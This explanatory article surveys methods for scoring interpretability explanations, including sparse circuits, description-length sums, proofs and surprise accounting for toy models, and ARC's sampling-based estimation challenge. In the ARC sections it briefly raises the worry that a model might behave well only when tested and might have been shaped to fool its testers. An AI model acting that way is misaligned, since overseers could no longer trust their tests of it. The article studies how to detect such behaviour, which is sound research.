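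The researchers spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, all 20 tasks would take one person about a month. Tasks like choosing a bracket involve far less than writing even a short story.

### What the frontier can and can't show

Gao and colleagues drew a second frontier, between a model's pretraining loss and the average size of its circuits. Each point is a different model rather than a different explanation of one model. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. Training for longer improved the predictions but usually made the circuits larger.

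Better models on this second frontier don't help explain a model that already exists. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the group had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best ones. As a partial remedy for the first problem, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks translating between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model predicted. They call these results preliminary. Yan and colleagues' method needs less training to get sparse weights because it starts from a finished model. On GPT-2, it matched the loss of a model trained to be sparse from the beginning while using less than 1% as many tokens.

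Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured a different trade-off between models. They left the weights dense but allowed only a few neurons in each MLP to be active at once. They trained 35 small models on TinyStories, and the final loss roughly followed

$$L = 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} \, K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of each MLP relative to the model's vectors and $K$ is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

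Their main model allows 8 active neurons out of 8,192 in each layer. Reproducing one of its predictions on a given prompt took a median of 12 neurons, with the attention heads still running as normal. However, a dense model with the same loss has only an eighth as many neurons in total. Either model can therefore look better on the frontier, depending on whether the tester counts active neurons or all of them.

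A frontier also depends on how the researcher removes the nodes outside the circuit. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on three tasks in English and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Setting the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, so the frontier improved although nobody understood the model any better. Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't aim only to improve the frontier.

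### Adding size and loss in bits

The sum comes from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version, the two-part code. To choose a hypothesis $H$ that explains data $D$, take the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to describe the data with its help. A curve that wiggles through every measurement leaves no errors to describe but takes many bits itself. A straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors. The smallest total usually belongs to something in between.

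For language models, the second term is the cross-entropy loss in another unit. Suppose a sender wants to transmit "began to whistle" to someone who has the same program for predicting text, and the program gives the three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it to the quarter for "began", then to the half of that quarter for "to", then to the eighth of what is left for "whistle". The final interval is 1/64 wide, so naming a number inside it takes about $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, and the receiver can work out all three words from that number. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, which is called arithmetic coding. It uses at most a bit or two more than the ideal length, however long the text is.

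The ideal length is the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probabilities. For $N$ tokens with an average loss of $L$ nats, this is $NL/\ln 2$ bits. If the explanation takes $S$ bits, the total is

$$T = S + \frac{N L}{\ln 2}.$$

The rule improves on loss alone because it also counts the extra code needed for each special case that corrects a mistake, so memorising the test text doesn't help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score for how hard an explanation is to vary is the same sum with its sign reversed.

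Grünwald also points out as a weakness that the length of the hypothesis depends on the code chosen for it, as the lengths of the classifier diagrams did. For the data, there is only one sensible way to turn probabilities into bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that the choice of precision matters too, because a two-part code for a neural network has to round the weights, and the amount of rounding changes the balance between the two terms.

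### An early use on sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the two-part code to sparse autoencoders. Here the sender transmits a model's activations instead of text. For each token, the message lists which units are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits, once, the table of weights that turns units back into activations. If $k$ of $D$ units are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

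$$k(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits.}$$

For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 units active and 7 bits for each active unit's strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance. The weight table also has to be sent once, which takes about 307 million bits at 16 bits per weight, so the autoencoder saves bits overall only after about 77,000 tokens.

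Ayonrinde and colleagues also considered an extreme autoencoder with a separate unit for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so only one unit is active at a time. They give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, still more than 1,405.

Giving each of a billion recorded activations its own unit would take only 30 bits per token, but the weight table would be a lookup table like the one Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to rule out. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that the table's size matters little on large datasets because it is fixed, which is true only if the number of units doesn't grow with the data.

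Counting bits can also rank autoencoders differently from counting active units. Suppose two features each appear half the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder with one unit for each feature has one active unit on average and needs 2 bits per example. Another has one unit for when only the first feature appears, one for when only the second appears and one for when both appear. It has 0.75 active units on average, but coding its three units separately takes 2.43 bits. The first autoencoder is simpler when measured in bits, and most people would agree that it is simpler.

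They trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared only those with the same reconstruction error. In the one with the shortest description, the units looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. The units looked like small fragments in autoencoders with more active units, and like whole digits in those with fewer. Because they fixed the error in advance and used bits only to measure size, this success supports the first rule more than the sum. Ayonrinde later co-wrote the paper with Gauderis that recommends fixing the error explicitly.

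### How the amount of text changes the verdict

In the formula for the total, the size $S$ stays the same while the second term grows with every token. Doubling the amount of text therefore doubles the number of bits saved by a lower loss, but doesn't change the number needed to write extra code. The earlier exception for italics took 30 bits to write down and saved 12 bits on the test text, so adding it would increase the total. On three times as much similar text, it would save 36 bits and reduce the total.

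The table applies the sum to the three invented programs. The totals are in millions of bits, with the smallest in bold.

| Program | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | **49.4** | 464.9 | 4,619.8 |
| Medium | 55.9 | **458.4** | 4,483.6 |
| Long | 63.8 | 465.0 | **4,477.1** |

Each program wins once, although none of them has changed. The long program has one megabyte more code than the medium one, which is 8 million bits, and it saves 0.01 nats per token. It starts to win when

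$$N = \frac{8{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 2}{0.01} \approx 555 \text{ million tokens.}$$

With more text, the file of this model's weights, which everyone rejected as an explanation at the start, beats the other explanations. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 248 megabytes, and it has no rise in loss. It beats the long program after about 15 billion tokens, less than half the 35 billion in the dataset that Gao and colleagues used to train their small models. With still more text, a larger language model that predicts the text better would beat the weights file, although it would not explain this model at all. The tester could prevent that by encoding text the model itself wrote, but the weights file would still eventually beat the other explanations.

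Delétang and colleagues measured the same effect in practice by using language models to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced the text to 8.9% of its original size. Adding the model's 14 gigabytes of weights raised the total to 1,408.9%, far more than sending that single gigabyte uncompressed. The smallest total, 17.7%, came from a transformer with 3.2 million parameters. If both models kept the same compression rates on more text of this kind, Llama 2 would have the smaller total after about 170 gigabytes.

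Larger models do generally keep compressing better. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares 80 language models on 14 categories of text and fits the results with a curve that falls as models grow, but more and more slowly. If the loss of an explanation of size $S$ followed a curve of the same shape, $L = c + aS^{-\beta}$, the total would be smallest when

$$S^{1+\beta} = \frac{a \beta N}{\ln 2}.$$

The best size would then keep growing with the amount of text. If $\beta$ were 0.3, ten times as much text would make the best size about six times as large. Nobody has measured this curve for explanations that people can read, so the exact rate is unknown. But as long as extra code keeps reducing the loss, it will save more bits than it adds once there is enough text.

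The sum can also miss a useful explanation, however much text the tester chooses. Suppose the medium program had a loss of 3.16 instead of 3.10. It would still be on the frontier, and a tester with a limit of 0.16 nats would choose it. But moving from the short program to the medium one would add a megabyte and reduce the loss by 0.04 nats, while the next megabyte, which leads to the long program, would reduce it by 0.07. Any amount of text large enough to justify the first megabyte would also justify the second. The program with the lowest sum would therefore change directly from the short one to the long one, at about 100 million tokens.

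### Choosing a rule

Setting a limit on lost performance suits someone who knows how much error a task can tolerate, such as a developer who needs to edit one behaviour. The developer should set the limit on the cases that matter rather than on average text. The frontier is better for comparing methods, because other people can apply their own limits to it. This comparison requires testing every explanation with the same text, ablation and measure of size.

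The sum works best when the problem fixes the amount of data. A researcher with a set collection of activations can use it to decide whether another unit improves the explanation enough to justify the extra bits. It also works for a small model with few enough possible inputs to count. Surprise accounting, which the next section explains, adds up bits in a similar way to judge explanations of a model's accuracy. A language model can run on any amount of text, so the tester would have to choose $N$, and that choice can determine which explanation scores better.

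None of these rules can determine the largest explanation a person can use. A bit of code and a bit of encoded text count equally in the sum, which makes sense when both have to be transmitted. But a reader has to study the code and never has to read the encoded text. Increasing the text from 100 million tokens to a billion gives the long program the smaller sum, but readers have no more time to study it. The size limit has to come from tests with readers, like the ones described in the previous section.

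A tester who wants to claim that people understand a model can therefore set a limit on loss based on the purpose and a limit on size based on the readers. With limits of 0.15 nats and 10,000 lines, all three programs fail, because the short one loses too much performance and the other two are too long. One of the three would still have the best sum, even though nobody has yet explained the model well enough.

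## Testing whether the explanation predicts the model's accuracy

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to work out how often it is right. A tester can therefore use an explanation to deduce the model's accuracy and compare the result with the true accuracy, rather than putting the explanation in place of part of the model. The file of weights passes every replacement test but fails this one, because nobody can deduce a model's accuracy by reading its weights, and running the model on a sample of inputs measures the accuracy without explaining it.

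### Proving that a small model is accurate

The strictest version of this test requires a mathematical proof. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the small model mentioned earlier, each from a different random starting point. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and it finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

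The copies all use the same simple method. The attention head puts more weight on larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so if the input is 12, 40, 7 and 25, the 40 gets over 100 million times as much weight as the 25.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. Each strategy guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model by combining a general argument, which holds for any model of this design, with a calculation on that model's weights. The table shows four of the strategies, with proof length again measured in operations and guaranteed accuracy averaged over the models.

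| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use the way attention rises with size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, but combining errors more crudely | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The second strategy checks only inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one of the others. If this kind of transformer is right on all of those, it is also right when the others appear together. For 12, 40, 7 and 25, it is enough to check inputs such as 40, 12, 12, 25 and 40, 7, 7, 25. The proof counts an input as a mistake unless it shows that the model gets it right, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to 95.3%, although the model is as accurate as before.

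The last column roughly measures what the proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour if everything the proof assumes about its structure were true. Trying every input assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The second strategy leaves about 16,000. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained.

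The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Some strategies replace the model's attention scores with simplified scores that depend only on the size of each number. Among proofs of about the same length, these strategies gave better guarantees for models whose actual scores were closer to the simplified ones. This is some evidence that the size of the guarantee measures how faithful an explanation is, at least for one toy task.

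### Why the guarantees get weaker

A guarantee of 70% accuracy is poor for a model that is right 99.9% of the time. The gap arises because a proof has to assume the worst case for the small effects that the explanation leaves out.

Suppose one part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 5 points on odd inputs and 1 point on even inputs, while another part gives it 1 point on odd inputs and 5 on even ones. The total lead is always 6 points. A proof that finds the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 2 points, because it combines an even input for the first part with an odd input for the second. Checking the parts together would fix this but make the proof longer. Gross and colleagues instead move the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases, which lengthens the proof less. This accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in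 the table.

The problem gets worse as networks grow. If 10,000 parts each add an error of 0.01 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel out and the total is typically about 1. If they all pointed the same way, the total would be 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless it can rule it out. Gross and colleagues had the same problem in their one-layer model. When they simplified several weight tables separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that such errors often have no short, readable explanation for why they don't accumulate.

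The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proving something has no structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect this. ARC therefore studies "heuristic explanations", which give a best estimate based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the zeros in π, the estimate is one in ten, and anyone who finds a pattern in the digits can revise it.

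*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) gives an estimate of this kind for a model that finds the largest number in a list. ARC reports that the reasoning roughly follows the proof that gave 95.3%, but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and that the resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy. Unlike a correct proof, the estimate carries no guarantee and can be wrong if the model has structure that nobody has noticed.

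### Counting surprises

ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to judge explanations that are not proofs. It adds two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation.}$$

The first quantity counts the things that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to work. The second measures how surprising the model's behaviour would still be to someone who knew only the explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss.

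ARC's example is a circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. The inputs feed seven AND and OR gates in the top half and another seven in the bottom half, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.

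The first clue is that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND gate. The total is now

$$1 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107.25 \text{ bits.}$$

The second clue is in the NOT gates. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate, so the two signals are always opposite. At the seven later pairs, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. When two partner gates are of different types, one AND and one OR, their outputs stay as opposed as their inputs were. When they are the same type, the opposition disappears. Someone who hasn't yet compared the gates has to treat both cases as equally likely, so the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the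 last gate. This raises the chance of TRUE to $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$. The 15 pairs of wires cost 15 bits, so the total is

$$16 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.78125} \approx 107.17 \text{ bits.}$$

The last clue is that partner gates are always of different types, which takes 7 bits to state, one for each pair of gates. NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so swapping the type of every gate and reversing every input reverses the output of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the final output. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

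| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates saves almost nothing by itself, but the final step depends on it. A researcher or program that kept only steps with a large immediate saving would have discarded it.

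We shouldn't expect any explanation of this circuit to have a total surprise below 23 bits. ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in reversed form and joining the halves with an OR gate. The choices in the top half didn't matter, but 23 others had to be right. A random circuit of the same shape would get them all right about once in 8.4 million tries, which corresponds to 23 bits of selection. ARC considers a model fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into the model, whether a person or a training algorithm did the selecting.

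### When a lookup table is good enough

This definition lets us decide whether a list of memorised answers counts as an explanation. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A lookup table checks the answers one by one, which adds up to 1,000 bits of surprise. If the correct answers came from coin tosses, training had to supply about 1,000 bits of selection, so no shorter explanation exists and the table is good enough. But if the answer is "yes" for every even number and the network looks only at the last digit, an explanation might need only 20 bits, and the table would miss why the network is right. A full explanation can therefore include a table of birthdays, but usually not a table of sums.

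The total resembles the two-part code for weighing size against loss, but it has a different purpose. Minimum description length selects a model for data. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, it would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit, with its 15 AND and OR gates, and measures how well someone can explain why it always outputs TRUE.

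Both methods share a weakness because they depend on what we choose to treat as the default. Specifying the final OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR gates are equally common. If nine gates in ten were OR gates, it would take about 0.15 bits. For a trained network, the right default is much less obvious, and so is the number of bits of selection that training supplied. The weights set an upper limit on that number, but for the small GPT-2 at 16 bits per weight, the limit is about two billion bits.

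### Competing with random sampling

ARC now mostly uses a more practical test, which compares an estimate of accuracy with the obvious alternative of trying the model on random inputs. For a model with true accuracy $p$, the average squared error of an estimate from $N$ random inputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

If a model is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate deduced from the model's structure matches sampling only if it is at least as accurate and uses no more computation than those 10,000 runs.

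ARC calls such an estimate "mechanistic". ARC's *Competing with sampling* doesn't formally define the term, but illustrates it with a model whose average output should be 0 according to a simple analysis. Suppose the model takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives about a million combinations. If someone tried 100 of them and the output was 1 every time, a statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known cases and leaves the rest at 0. It can rise to 1 only when someone finds a structural reason why the output is always 1.

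This prevents anyone from passing the test without finding a reason, though it looks perverse. It also reflects ARC's concern that a model might behave well whenever somebody tests it, in which case its good behaviour on the tested inputs would be no evidence of how it behaves on other inputs.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it can use a suitable explanation of the model. The explanation can be about as long as the model's list of weights. Without a further requirement, the "explanation" could simply be a statement of the model's accuracy. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, fixes the first part at random, and requires an estimate of the average output over the second part. An explanation can't list all the answers because there are far too many possible first parts.

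ARC has not proved the principle, but if true, it could help estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can measure the conditions separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply their probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples. However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a single hidden trigger sets off all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

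In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) says ARC moved away from counting bits because it had found it hard to say why anyone needs an explanation with a low total surprise, while a method that estimates rare failures better than sampling is clearly useful. On language models with one to four layers, ARC's best method based on model internals beat plain random sampling. But it did worse than sampling methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output, so the conjecture had not yet led to the most accurate method for trained transformers.

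### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which ARC released in January 2026, is a set of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a short list of numbers, $h$, as their memory:

$$h \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(W_{hh}\, h + W_{hi}\, x).$$

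After the last number, a third table of weights turns the memory into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Not understood |

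With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's handmade network for this case uses only the weights 1 and −1. After reading $x_0$ and $x_1$, its memory contains $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. For 3 followed by 1, these values are 0 and 2, so the second position gets the higher score.

The trained 10-parameter network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where the coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. This small mismatch causes an error on about one input in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating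 the error rate as precisely from random inputs would take tens of thousands of samples.

The total surprise is about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from the signs of the 10 weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 from the comparisons in the first four regions, and 11 from each of the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, because training probably had to make those values nearly equal.

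Checking every region separately works only because there are six. The number of regions grows exponentially as the network reads more numbers, and the total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 stores the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. For the sequence 4, 9, 6, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 4 and 9, and neuron 4 takes the values 4, 5 and 0. ARC also worked out what three more neurons do. One stores the gap between the largest number so far and the latest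 number. The other two store the same gap but leave out one of the recent numbers when finding the largest. This helps find the second-largest number, because it is the maximum once the largest is left out, just as leaving 9 out of 4, 9 and 6 gives a maximum of 6.

ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn, finds the maximum of the rest, and is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network has 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. The handmade network also avoids many of the trained network's mistakes, so it can't explain them. ARC understands part of what the trained network does, but can't deduce its 95.3% accuracy well enough to compete with sampling.

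ARC counts five neurons with clear roles and a working reconstruction as a failure because explaining the easy parts earns no credit on its test. The same result would count as a success in many papers. The small GPT-2 has about 287,000 times as many parameters as this network.

### Progress since January 2026

ARC turned the failure into an open challenge to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out success by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

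Readers soon made some progress in describing the network. One closely fit the activity of four neurons with a simple formula that uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the memory follows a spiral as the network reads the sequence. But they found much of this by watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to derive such patterns from the weights.

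Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the networks as uninterpreted and said that matching sampling "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. Their method tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer without running the network on any inputs. For example, if a single neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output after ReLU of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

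On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With a budget that allowed about 5,700 random samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with a relative error below 30%. However, these networks had random weights, so they contained no learned structure to find, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem.

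ARC and the competition site AIcrowd organised a contest with more than $150,000 in prizes to find better methods for deep networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the main phase began on 18 June and increased the networks' depth from 8 layers to 32. ARC allows any method but strongly expects the best ones to be mechanistic.

One entry shows why the word "mechanistic" matters. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than random sampling. The method runs the same carefully spaced set of inputs through every network, so it beats random sampling without revealing anything about how a particular network works. If ARC judged explanations only by error and computation, this method would count as an explanation.

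AI systems may make small trained networks easier to explain. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analysing small networks. It could run each network at most 50 times and could not train anything. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 256 of the 271 that also depended on a stated statistical model, such as inputs that follow a bell curve. The AlgZoo challenge is of this second kind, but a solution must also use no more compute than sampling. GPT-6 Astra solved only 69% of the problems that depended on real data it hadn't seen. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, it had relied on false assumptions without checking them, which is also the main danger with a heuristic explanation.

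### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC openly accepts that an explanation could pass its test and still mean nothing to a person. It expects a full explanation of a neural network to be written in a formal language, to be as hard for people to understand as the network itself, and possibly to be as large. An algorithm uses the explanation to produce the estimate. At the end of the AlgZoo announcement, ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

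This is a serious objection for anyone who wants what Bushnaq wants. Nobody would learn how GPT-4 talks from an estimate that it predicts 60% of tokens correctly, however well the estimate follows from the weights. Like machine-checked proofs, such an estimate would also deal only with failures that somebody has already defined. A limit on the number of lines would rule out nearly every explanation of the kind ARC has in mind.

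The objection is weaker if the purpose is to rule out rare dangerous behaviour, because a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is then more useful than an understandable account that leaves out the rare inputs. ARC hopes to train models against such an estimate to reduce the risk of failures, including ones that never occurred in testing. Researchers would still need a way to check that the explanation hasn't missed the structure that causes a catastrophe.

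Language models pose a further difficulty because their accuracy depends on the text as well as the weights. The AlgZoo networks receive random numbers from a known formula, but no such formula exists for what people write. One researcher at ARC proposes learning about the text from samples while still reasoning mechanistically about the model, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped the text to do so. ARC has spent very little time on this so far, and it also lacks a settled way to describe the structure that training creates. The same researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

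## Ways a good score can mislead, and how to check

Researchers still judge explanations of language models mostly by replacement tests and similar scores, because nobody can yet deduce a model's accuracy from its structure. An explanation can score well without being right. For example, it may be too vague to fail, or its score may come from how the researchers set up the test. Researchers know how to check for most of these problems, and checking usually takes less work than finding the explanation did.

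### Descriptions that are too broad

"Everywhere" is a useless answer to the question of where in a text a particular weight affects a model's predictions, even though it can't leave anything out. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had to guard against such answers in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, where they used a language model to describe single weights automatically.

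They set one weight to zero and recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed most. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read those positions, with eight tokens of context on each side, and wrote 100 short Python conditions, each true at some positions and false at others. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, the condition is true when the token is "import" or "from".

To score a condition $f$, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where $f$ is true, which gives a loss of $L_f$. They also restored it only where $f$ is false, which gives $L_{\neg f}$. If $L_0$ is the original loss and $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, then

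$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recovery} &= 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},\\
\text{score} &= \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it where $f$ is true leaves a rise of 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best condition scores at least 0.75 and has coverage of at most 0.5. Coverage is the share of positions where the condition is true.

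The condition "always true" gets a perfect score, and only the limit on coverage rules it out. It restores the weight everywhere, so $L_f = L_0$ and the recovery is 1. The opposite condition is never true, so the weight stays out everywhere, the inverse is 0 and the score is 1.

For most conditions, the inverse adds little information to the recovery. The loss is an average over positions, so any part of the effect not recovered where $f$ is true is usually recovered where it is false. In the published examples, the two numbers add up to almost exactly 1, such as 0.94 and 0.07, or 0.27 and 0.73. A vague condition that is true at 45% of positions, including every "import" and "from", would therefore also score close to 1. A condition that is true at a random 45% of positions would score only about 0.45, so a high score shows that the condition includes the right places. To find out whether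 it also includes many wrong ones, a tester can check the coverage and whether a narrower condition recovers as much.

### Descriptions fitted to their own text

The best of 100 conditions will sometimes fit the text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each winning condition again on text that Gemini had not seen. For a stricter "robust" rate, they used ten more pieces of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

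| Model | Same text | Held-out text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first model seems to have about three times as many interpretable weights as Pythia-70m on the original text, but nearly 40 times as many on the robust measure. Fresh text hardly affected the sparse model's rate but more than halved Pythia's, so many of Pythia's conditions described the original text rather than the weight. The further fall in the last column is partly due to noise, because many weights have such small effects that their scores change from one piece of text to the next. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia.

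These percentages still depend on the method. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any column of the table. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models. A low score may mean only that the permitted form of condition was too limited. For one weight that affects when the model closes a string, the best condition using only the current token scored −0.98, while a condition that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. Even the successful conditions describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

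### Scores that depend on the ablation

The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it calculates probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the logit was for the right name than for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit kept 87% of it when they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages.

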